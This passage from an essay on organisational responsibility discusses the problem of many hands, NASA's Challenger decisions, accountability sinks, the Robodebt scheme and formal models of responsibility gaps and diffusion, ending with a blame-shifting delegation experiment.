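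In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that bureaucracy replaces moral responsibility for a result with technical responsibility for doing a task well. Most people in a large organisation work several steps away from the final result. They judge themselves, and their superiors judge them, by how well they do their own step. For example, a railway official who scheduled a deportation train could take pride in its running on time.

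Bauman's argument has serious limits as an explanation of the Holocaust. German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews at close range, where they could not avoid seeing the result, and many of the organisers, including Eichmann, believed in what they were doing. The argument fits the benefits office better, because nobody there wants to hurt the claimants. An auditor would count how many claims the caseworker cleared and how often she misapplied the rule, so the cleaner's case would count as one claim cleared correctly.

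### Blaming the top, everyone, or each person separately

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) gave the name "the problem of many hands" to the difficulty of finding a responsible person among many contributors. He thought both of the usual solutions distort the idea of responsibility.

Under the hierarchical approach, whoever is at the top takes the blame. This is simple, but the minister may have known nothing about the model, and blaming her alone would excuse the manager, who knew much more. Accepting blame can also become a ritual. President Kennedy publicly accepted responsibility for the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and his approval rating went up.

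The collective approach blames everyone in the organisation. It treats an official who argued against a policy the same as one who pushed it through, so people have little reason to object.

Thompson proposed personal responsibility instead. He holds an official responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped cause it (the causal test) and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional test). These tests are close to the control and knowledge conditions that philosophers set for blame in general. The causal test is easy to meet, because a person's contribution need not have been enough to produce the outcome alone.

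Officials have standard excuses for each test, and some are weak. The caseworker might say that a colleague would have confirmed the stop if she had not. That is probably true, but she was the one who confirmed it, so she was a cause of the harm. The analyst might say that he only gave advice. This helps him if the manager used the advice in a surprising way, but much less if he knew that his firm was selling the model to an office that stops payments. Compulsion is usually a weak excuse too, because a caseworker who risks an awkward meeting is under some pressure but still has a choice. She has a much better excuse if she would lose her job.

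Thompson's approach needs somebody to find out who did what and who knew what, which can take years. The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens compared it with the alternatives in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998):

| Model | Who answers for the harm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The organisation itself | The costs may fall on people who did nothing wrong |
| Hierarchical | The person at the top | She may not have known or been able to prevent it |
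| Collective | Every member equally | People who objected get the same blame |
| Individual | Each person, for her own part | Outsiders can rarely see who did what |

Bovens preferred the individual model, but he recognised that it is fair only if employees can act on their own judgment. It would be unreasonable to blame a caseworker for following a bad rule if she had no way to refuse and would be punished for telling anyone outside the office. He therefore argued for more protection for employees who dissent or disclose wrongdoing.

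Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the corporate model in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organisation can itself be to blame if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgments about its options from the evidence, and has enough control to act on those judgments. A department with a complaints file, a legal team and the power to change its rules could meet all these conditions even if no single employee did. (A group's voting rules can also commit it to a conclusion that most of its members reject.)

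Pettit illustrates the argument with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. The manslaughter prosecution still failed, because the law then required a guilty individual senior enough to represent the company, and the court found none. If responsibility belongs only to individuals, a company can reduce its exposure by spreading bad practices across so many people that nobody's share is serious.

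List and Pettit argue that blaming an organisation need not let the people inside it escape, because its responsibility comes in addition to theirs, and people can also be to blame for how they set the organisation up. That seems right in principle, but in practice a government department cannot go to prison and pays any compensation out of taxes, so blaming it may have very little effect on the people who ran it.

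### How NASA came to accept a known fault

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *System Effects*, and earlier in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that everyone at NASA knew about the problem with the rings, and that people kept launching because they had followed the procedures and believed it was safe. She rejects the more obvious explanation that managers hid the problem or broke the rules to keep to their schedule. For the book she relied mainly on documents from before the accident. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she expected hindsight to distort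 what people said in interviews.

NASA's original design did not allow hot gas to reach the O-rings, but gas reached them on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers officially recorded the damage as a problem, studied it, decided the risk was acceptable and launched again. They did the same each time more damage appeared. Their mistake was to judge each new case mostly against the damage they had already accepted, rather than against the design.

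Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers tried to fix damage to the rocket by using a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. After flights with damage, later flights would have little or none, so the engineers thought the latest repair had worked. Vaughan calls these mixed signals. A bad result could also seem too unusual to matter. In January 1985, a launch after several exceptionally cold nights in Florida caused some of the worst damage so far, but nobody expected weather like that again soon. Later the damage became so common that people took it as a sign that the rocket was behaving as predicted.

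Before the Challenger disaster, whenever the first O-ring in a joint of the shuttle's booster rockets leaked, the second one held. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its requirements for the rings, so minor erosion no longer stopped a launch. Engineers were now relying on the second ring, which had been a backup for a failure that was never supposed to happen.

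They also had tests that seemed to justify this. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring about a third as deeply as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought this was absurd. He argued that if a bridge is not supposed to crack and a crack goes a third of the way through a beam, something is wrong with the bridge that its engineers don't understand, and it doesn't have a safety factor of three.

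Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Any of the formal reviews NASA held before each launch could have ended it. The Flight Readiness Review had four levels, was open to everyone, and encouraged people to attack one another's conclusions. But the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their data and analysis. When the engineers concluded that the rings were safe, each level based its own conclusion on theirs. Like the councils that bought a scoring model because earlier councils had, the reviewers signed off without adding much evidence. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the people at the top could not see how serious the problem was even though nobody was hiding anything.

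NASA also needed to launch on time to keep its funding from Congress. It grounded the shuttle for obviously dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a full study of a problem the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against launching in the cold, but they did not have enough data to prove that it was unsafe. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them and approved the launch. Some of those on the conference call later said that the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. The people in charge had become more willing to risk an unsafe launch than an unnecessary delay, apparently without discussing the change.

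Vaughan's account is convincing about the years before that evening, but less so about the evening itself. A manager at an earlier review could honestly say that the specialists had found the rings safe, but the managers on the call had just heard specialists say the opposite. By Thompson's tests, they are harder to excuse than anyone before them, even if the same habits explain why they went ahead.

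The presidential commission emphasised bad decisions by managers, who were then transferred or retired early. Vaughan thinks this left most of the causes in place. The commission also told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over all its safety staff, but NASA let each centre keep its own safety office, funded by the activities it was supposed to check. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry because a piece of foam had struck it during launch. Engineers had seen foam break off for years and had come to treat it as normal.

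### Rules that nobody can be asked to change

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which complaints go to someone with no power over the decision and never reach the people who have that power. The decision may come from a rule book, a computer system or an official list of best practices. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and the passengers shout at the woman at the desk. She did not cancel it, company policy stops her from rebooking them, and she has no way of telling the people who wrote the policy how it affects passengers.

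Davies's main principle is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they could change it. The benefits office does badly by this standard. If the cleaner phones, she reaches a caseworker who can apologise and note the call but cannot raise the cut-off or restart her payments before a review. The manager could do both, but he receives only a monthly total of payments stopped.

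Accountability sinks have real uses. Claimants have nothing to gain by threatening or bribing a caseworker who cannot make exceptions, and she does not have to decide whose rent matters most. Somebody wrote the rule and somebody can usually change it, so people are still to blame for the harm it causes, but the sink cuts them off from those who know about that harm. An office can test for this quite easily by following one complaint to see whether it reaches a person who could act on it.

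### How Robodebt produced false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government treated hundreds of thousands of people roughly as the invented benefits office treated the cleaner. The Department of Social Services (here, the policy department) was in charge of welfare law and policy. The Department of Human Services (the payments department) paid the benefits and collected the debts. A royal commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), from the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduces much of the commission's overview.

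Before Robodebt, the payments department compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and picked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year. An officer reviewed each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for the pay details. Under Robodebt, the department sent the person a letter instead. If she did not reply, or if she confirmed that the employer's total was correct, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.

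But the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
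| What averaging showed | $500 | $500 |

She now appears to have hidden $500 in earnings every fortnight she was on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been overpaid by $200 each fortnight, or $2,600 in total. A 10% penalty raises the apparent debt to $2,860, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the other half of the year, but that does not help her because she was not claiming benefits then.

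If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the system would have divided $13,000 by 13 and got the right answer, but employers only had to name the financial year. Even with exact dates, averaging works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. An expert who wrote a report for the royal commission points out in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings were unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

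In many cases, replying did not help. A woman who logged on and truthfully confirmed that she had earned $13,000 that year got no warning that the department would use her answer to calculate a debt. If she disagreed, she had to prove what she had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Britain's Post Office similarly made its branch managers explain shortfalls that its Horizon software had produced.

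The system also worked as an accountability sink. Staff designing the letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to go online, and compliance officers had instructions to send callers online too. In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most would never correct the figures. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

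### Who had legal advice and who assumed it was settled

The policy department asked its own lawyers about the plan in 2014, and in November they advised that averaging did not comply with the law. According to SBS, the department did not pass that advice on. Meanwhile, the payments department was developing the proposal by itself. One of its assistant directors, Tenille Collins, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts, and her director, Jason Ryman, agreed but felt he had no time to stop (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

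Ministers learned of the lawyers' conclusion without receiving the advice itself. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the policy department thought the plan would need a change in the law. On 20 February he agreed that the two departments should work on that. By 3 March they had a draft for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and said the plan needed no new law and would not change how income was assessed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

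The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs how this happened. On 27 February, Mark Withnell, a senior manager in the payments department, told two policy officials that the revised plan would not involve averaging, and he deleted the reference to it from the draft. The officials later realised that averaging was still part of the plan, but by then they had accepted the payments department's argument that it was nothing new. Their superior, Serena Wilson, continued to believe for some time that averaging had been removed. Other departments, particularly Finance, must have understood that the savings could only come from automatic averaging, but they saw no problem with the proposal.

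The ministers on the committee mostly read summaries by the Department of Finance, and paid "usually scant regard" to the full proposals attached to them. Morrison's area alone had 51 proposals that year. The ministers relied on these summaries and on the departments' signatures. The policy officials accepted the payments department's view of the law, and the branch that designed the scheme had not properly involved its own department's lawyers. Most of these people could point to somebody else who had apparently settled the question.

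The argument that averaging was nothing new resembles the reasoning about the O-rings. Officers had sometimes used averaging as a last resort when an investigation had not found enough information, often with the person's agreement. Ryman and a colleague thought that using it on anyone who failed to reply was no different in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepts that they honestly believed this. But a method once used for a few hard cases had become the normal way to settle a large share of 866,857 planned reviews. The royal commission, however, found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved thought the plan no longer needed a change in the law.

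By the beginning of 2017, newspapers were full of false debts, and officials had many more chances to stop.

| Advice or warning | What officials did |
|---|---|
| In early 2017, a policy department lawyer supported averaging "as a last resort", without citing any law | Gave it to the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, and at first left out the 2014 advice |
| Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Dealt with those individual cases and carried on averaging |
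| PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy, prepared a critical report | Never took delivery of it |
| In August 2018, a law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | Never asked for a final version |
| In March 2019, government solicitors advised that averaging could not prove one claimant's debt | Recalculated her debt on other evidence, in the hope of ending her court case, and took steps to consult the Solicitor-General |
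| In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | Settled another court case and stopped relying on averaging alone |

When the Ombudsman asked for earlier legal advice, officials in the policy department gave him the 2014 advice and incorrectly told him that the payments department had since changed the plan to deal with it. He decided not to question the scheme's legality, and in April 2017 he reported that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report to critics as proof that averaging was lawful. The report looked like independent confirmation, but it depended heavily on what the two departments had told him.

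The tribunal's decisions were too easy to ignore because it did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not easily use a successful case to support their own. The payments department could have appealed, and a higher ruling might have settled the law for everyone, but the department avoided such a ruling by changing only the individual debts.

### What happened to the people involved

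The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay a further $475 million in compensation. The state as an organisation has therefore paid fairly heavily for the scheme, though with taxpayers' money.

The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and criticised ministers as well as officials. According to the Goulburn Post, Christian Porter, who followed Morrison as social services minister, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had. Neilson (2023) reports in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that the commission also found the two departments' in-house lawyers were "compromised".

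In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that twelve current and former officials had breached its code of conduct, but it could not fine or demote those who had already left.

The royal commission also referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter. In April 2024 that body decided not to investigate any of them. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent delegate then recommended investigating them all. The resulting report, published in March 2026, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled the policy department in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison and three others of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson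 for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use some of the most important testimony. Both had retired from the public service.

The commission heard all 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised this, arguing that exposing corrupt conduct itself benefits the public.

The findings on Morrison show how much the kind of responsibility at issue matters. The royal commission had raised the possibility that he dishonestly avoided the obvious question of why a plan that needed a new law in February no longer needed one in March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his evidence that he had not noticed any inconsistency. It added that if he had asked, his department would probably have told him it now understood the plan better, and he could reasonably have accepted that answer.

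This may well be enough to clear him of corruption, which in his case would have required dishonesty or bad faith. It is a weaker defence against blame in general. A person can be at fault for not asking a question even if the answer would have been misleading. And a minister who asked might have wanted to see the legal advice, which the policy department had. The commission says that serious maladministration is often not corruption, so its decision to clear four people does not mean they did nothing wrong.

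The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) thought that competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law. One of its 57 recommendations was that officials attach any legal advice on the need for new legislation when a plan goes to Cabinet. The government had adopted this by February 2026. The change makes it harder for one department to keep such advice to itself, but it would not have helped much in 2015 if ministers had read only the summaries. Another recommendation, which may do more, would make the standard checklist state plainly what legal risks a plan carries and who gave the advice, so that a minister in a hurry could quickly see whether any lawyer had looked at it.

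## Decision procedures that leave no one, or too many, responsible

Investigators took years to establish what each Robodebt official had known. But even when everyone knows exactly who did what, the rules for reaching a decision can make no one responsible for the result, or several people. Some computer scientists and philosophers study these rules mathematically by asking who had the power to prevent a given outcome.

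In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call a person counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Being able to make the outcome less likely is not enough. They say a procedure allows diffusion if it can lead to an outcome that two or more people could each have prevented, and has a gap if it can lead to an outcome that nobody could have prevented alone. These definitions cover only people's power to prevent outcomes, not how responsible they feel or whether they deserve blame.

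Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give examples of diffusion, where more than one party is responsible, and of a gap, where no one is. In the first example, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both do, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. The second example starts from the rule in many American states that a prisoner on death row is spared only if a clemency board and the governor both support it. Suppose both refuse, and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent. Neither could have guaranteed his survival, because the other might have refused anyway, so neither is responsible.

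### Three rules for the same office

Suppose an analyst and a caseworker at the benefits office each look at a claim without knowing what the other will decide. The office could combine their judgments in several ways.

| Rule | Who could have prevented a wrongful stop | Who could have prevented a wrongful payment |
|---|---|---|
| The payment continues only if both clear it | Nobody (gap) | Both (diffusion) |
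| The payment stops only if both approve the stop | Both (diffusion) | Nobody (gap) |
| The caseworker decides after hearing the analyst | The caseworker | The caseworker |

If the office needs both the analyst and the caseworker to clear the cleaner's payment and neither does, each can say that clearing it would not have been enough. If it needs both to approve stopping the payment and they do, either could have saved her seven weeks' money by refusing. Only the last rule always leaves exactly one person counterfactually responsible. That person is the caseworker, who could have ignored the analyst's advice.

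Both two-person rules leave a gap in responsibility for one kind of mistake and diffuse responsibility for the other. The manager might still prefer one of them, because a procedure also has to produce good decisions. If the analyst and the caseworker each independently misjudge 10% of claims, requiring both to agree before stopping a payment cuts wrongful stops from 10% of valid claims to 1%, as any independent second check would, but the office keeps paying 19% of improper claims instead of 10%. The American rule for launching nuclear missiles involves a similar trade-off. Even after the president gives the order, two officers have to turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, each of the three people could have prevented it, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of making a launch harder.

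Having people act in turn can close a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles that must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they dress without consulting and all choose different colours, the team is disqualified and nobody could have prevented it alone. If Ann dresses first and the men see her choice, either man could match her, so both are counterfactually responsible for a disqualification. If Ann dresses last, only she is responsible, because she can always match one of the men.

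Taking turns does not always help, though. If the clemency board decides first and refuses, the governor cannot save the prisoner, and even the board could not have guaranteed that the prisoner would live.

### Why avoiding diffusion means giving one person the decision

Naumov and Tao call someone a dictator at a given point in a procedure if, from then on, she can guarantee whichever possible result she chooses, whatever the others do. The term is neutral: a caseworker who has the final say on one claim is a dictator over that claim. An elected dictatorship is a procedure in which, whatever course it takes, somebody is a dictator at some point. "Elected" means only that the process determines who this person is.

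"Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making" proves that any procedure without diffusion, meaning one that never leaves several people responsible for the same outcome, is an elected dictatorship. In an elected dictatorship, the participants choose one person, who then makes the decision alone. If only two people take part, one of them must be the dictator from the start.

The benefits office illustrates the main idea of the proof. Suppose the analyst goes first and can either stop a payment or pass the claim to the caseworker, who then decides. If the caseworker wrongly lets the payment continue, both she and the analyst could have stopped it. To avoid diffusion, the office would have to take away the analyst's power to stop payments. In general, whoever makes the last real choice could have chosen differently, so avoiding diffusion requires that nobody else could have ruled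 out what she chose. All the options must therefore still be open when the decision reaches her, which makes her a dictator.

With only two people, the analyst cannot have a choice between deciding the claim himself and handing it to the caseworker, because if the caseworker got it wrong, he could have prevented the mistake by keeping the claim. With three people, he could choose whether the caseworker or the manager decides. He would not be counterfactually responsible for the result, because he could not guarantee what either would do.

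Responsibility can be diffused even when one agent is a dictator, meaning that it can secure either outcome. The US Congress, treated as a single agent, is a dictator in this sense because it can reject any bill or pass it over the president's veto. But if Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both could have made it law, the president by not vetoing it and Congress by overriding the veto.

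A companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), has a similar theorem about gaps. When the decision is yes or no and everyone knows all the earlier moves, a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem fails with three options. Suppose the caseworker crosses out one of "pay in full", "pay half" and "stop", and the analyst picks from the other two. The caseworker could have prevented any result by crossing it out, so there is never a gap, yet neither of them can guarantee a particular result.

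### What the theorems leave out

The theorem about diffusion covers only procedures in which people take turns, know every earlier move, and leave nothing to chance. Voting by secret ballot doesn't meet these conditions. If three caseworkers vote on a claim at the same time and the majority wins, there is no diffusion and no dictator, but only because no one is ever responsible. No single voter can guarantee anything, since the other two could always outvote her.

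If the three vote aloud, one after another, the answer depends on the order. In each of these cases the office wrongly stops a payment by two votes to one:

| First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Who could have guaranteed that the payment continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Continue | Nobody |
| Stop | Continue | Stop | The third voter |
| Continue | Stop | Stop | The second and third voters |

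Two people voted for the wrongful stop in each case. It is hard to believe that the number of people to blame could be none, one or two depending only on who spoke first.

The theorem also covers responsibility for every result, good or bad. An office concerned only with wrongly stopped payments could avoid diffusion of responsibility for them by requiring both people to clear each payment, but this would leave a responsibility gap whenever the first person refused.

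People often lack full information too. In the companion paper, Naumov and Tao describe Alice holding a long straw and a short one while Bob picks. One of his two choices was certain to win, but we would not blame him for losing, because he did not know which. They therefore also require that the person knew how to prevent the outcome. With this condition, a procedure can be free of responsibility gaps even if, in some of the ways it can go, no one person ever knows how to bring about whichever result she chooses.

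How this condition applies to the cleaner's case depends on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is that the payment stops, a caseworker who decided alone knew how to prevent it. But if the outcome is that the office gets the claim wrong, she knew no better than Bob did how to prevent it.

### How hard it is to check a procedure

Jiang and Naumov asked how hard it is to find out whether a procedure has gaps or diffusion in responsibility for bad results, considering only procedures in which each person acts once, in a fixed order. With a few people, it is possible to list every combination of choices, but thirty people with two options each have more than a billion combinations. They therefore assumed that the procedure is written as a logical formula, which can be much shorter than a full list.

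A procedure has no gaps if, for every combination of choices that ends badly, there is a person who could have prevented the harm by an action that works for every response later people might have made. Computer scientists call the class of problems with this pattern (for every, there is, for every) Π3. Jiang and Naumov proved that checking for gaps is Π3-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class.

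Checking that a procedure avoids diffusion is Π2-complete, which involves one fewer alternation ("for every", then "there is"). For every bad result, every pair of people and everything those two might have done instead, later people must have had some response that would have defeated at least one of the pair's alternatives. Most computer scientists think even this problem is harder than problems like timetabling, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check.

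Oddly, checking that a procedure has neither fault is also only Π2-complete, so it is easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone. In a procedure with exactly one responsible person for every bad result, once somebody has the power to guarantee a good result, the whole decision is hers and nothing anyone does after her turn can matter. This makes the pattern simpler to check.

These results describe the worst cases. Anyone could check a four-person office by hand, and many large procedures may also be easy to check. The results matter more for systems where many people and programs contribute to each decision, because no general method is likely to check all such systems quickly.

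### Responsibility for different parts of an outcome

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a less demanding test than counterfactual responsibility. They hold a person responsible for an outcome, even if she lacked full control over it, when she helped to cause it and could have done something less likely to contribute to it. They call an outcome for which nobody is responsible a void.

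Voids can still occur under this test. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each guesses between a station and a café. They guess differently and miss each other. Neither is responsible, because going to the other place would have been no more likely to work.

People can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. In their example, an economics department's hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice study social choice theory (the mathematics of collective decisions), while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice helped produce the tie, and so helped get Ben hired. That member is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man. Voting for Charlie would have made the hiring of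 a social choice theorist less likely. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a social choice theorist, and only the chair is responsible for both.

Braham and van Hees proved that, within a large class of procedures, those without a dictator can avoid voids only by allowing fragmentation. Accepting fragmentation to avoid voids seems worthwhile for the benefits office. The analyst might be responsible for the cleaner's inflated score, and the manager for stopping payments before anyone reviewed them. Each could claim that the other's part was the important one, but the cleaner would at least have someone to question about each part.

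### Degrees of responsibility

Another approach is to treat responsibility as a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count how many other things would have had to be different before one person's act made the difference between the outcome happening and not happening. If the smallest such number is N, her degree of responsibility is:

1 ÷ (N + 1)

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1.

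| Outcome | Counterfactually responsible | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 in a secret ballot | Nobody | 1/6 for each voter |
| 6–5 in a secret ballot | Nobody | 1 for each of the six |
| Both had to approve the stop, and both did | Both | 1 each |
| Both had to clear the payment, and neither did | Nobody | 1/2 each |

The gaps in the table disappear on this measure. The degrees also do not add up to a fixed total, since each of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election has degree 1.

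According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate it. But it is an awkward measure of blame, because people can lower their degree of responsibility by persuading others to join them. Suppose six members of an eleven-person committee vote for a rule they know to be cruel, and then persuade the other five to vote for it too. Each of the six now has a degree of 1/6 instead of 1, although none has behaved any better. Chockler and Halpern don't claim to measure moral responsibility, and they deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them.

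The analyst's degree of responsibility also depends on what the model includes. If the model includes the caseworker's habit of always following his advice, then different advice would have kept the cleaner's payment going, and his degree is 1. If it treats her decision as independent of his advice, his degree is 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) accepts that there may be no single right model.

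Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she knew before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have known may matter more than what she did know.

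Suppose the caseworker's confirmation determines whether a payment stops, and she believes one stop in ten is a mistake. Her degree of blame for a wrongful stop is then 0.1. If she has noticed the problem with four-weekly wages and thinks this claimant is 70% likely to be a victim of it, her degree of blame is 0.7. Her degree of responsibility is 1 in both cases.

### Whether control is the right test

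Counterfactual responsibility can pick out the wrong person. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry ran into the back of his car. On their analysis, the lorry driver could not have avoided the crash even by braking, but the uncle could have avoided it by driving on. The uncle is therefore the only one counterfactually responsible, although he was trying to obey the law. Most people would want to know why the lorry was so close behind him, but the model leaves this out because it starts with the lorry already there.

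The test can also excuse people too easily. The definition comes from the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they had an alternative to it. Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 to argue against it. Suppose a caseworker confirms a stop that she knows is wrong, and the manager would have overruled her if she had refused. She could not have prevented the stop, but it would be strange to excuse her for that reason when she never tried.

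Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, makes a similar objection that applies directly to responsibility gaps. Two workers in separate rooms of a chemical plant can prevent an explosion only if both press a button at the same moment. Each decides to keep reading a magazine instead. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, but if that excused them, each would escape blame because the other had also behaved badly. Sartorio thinks one worker's wrongdoing cannot excuse the other's, and that both are responsible for the explosion. If one button had jammed, she thinks the worker at the other button would be to blame for not trying, but not for the explosion.

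This seems right, and it means that many formal gaps are not gaps in moral responsibility. If the analyst and the caseworker both carelessly refuse to clear the cleaner's payment, neither should be excused by the other's carelessness. Braham and van Hees's test gives the same result. Suppose the caseworker clears nine valid claims in ten. By clearing the payment himself, the analyst would have cut the chance of a wrongful stop from 100% to 10%, which is surely enough to make him responsible for refusing. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher also base a measure of responsibility on how much a person's act changes the probability of a bad result. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue more generally that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible when people act together. If they are right, there is less need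 to blame the office itself as an agent.

The formal test is still useful for designing a procedure. For each mistake an office might make, the manager can ask who could prevent it without anyone else's agreement. If nobody could, he could give a named person the power to restart any payment, and send her the complaints so that she knows when to use it. If only one person could, he should check that she can get the information she needs. A rule that leaves everything to the caseworker has no gaps and no diffusion, but it may put all the responsibility on the person who knows least about the model.

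An analysis of responsibility should also include the person who chooses the procedure. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can answer a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, who vote by secret ballot. No committee member could have guaranteed either answer, but the dean could have guaranteed either one by answering alone, and so is counterfactually responsible whatever the committee decides. The manager at the benefits office is in much the same position, because he could have kept the cleaner's payments going by choosing a different rule. Naumov and Tao remark that university administrators seem to like passing unpopular decisions to committees. Doing so would not shield them from blame if everyone else judged responsibility this way.

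## Delegating a decision to escape blame for it

A dean who hands an unpopular question to a committee is still responsible for the answer under Naumov and Tao's formal test. Most people are more lenient, and Bartling and Fischbacher measured by how much in an experiment with real money. They also tested whether people delegate to avoid blame.

### A game with a deputy

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes an experiment in which students in Zurich played in groups of four and divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player could give everybody 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and a second player, the deputy, and 1 each to the two receivers. He could also leave the choice to the deputy, who could not refuse it or pass it on. Before any punishment, the deputy always earned the same as he did, and she had no special knowledge, so he had none of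 the usual good reasons to delegate.

One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. All the receivers said beforehand what they would do in each situation. They took almost nothing from anyone after an equal split. After an unequal one they mostly punished whoever had made the choice:

| How the unequal split came about | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the deputy |
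|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| He delegated and the deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, when his only other option was the equal split | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| He delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

By delegating, the first player avoided about 70% of the punishment, although every receiver knew that he could have chosen the equal split himself.

Delegating also paid best. A first player who chose the unequal split ended up with 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points on average, and one who chose the equal split with about 4.8. When first players delegated, 40% of deputies chose the unequal split, so a delegator could expect:

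0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points

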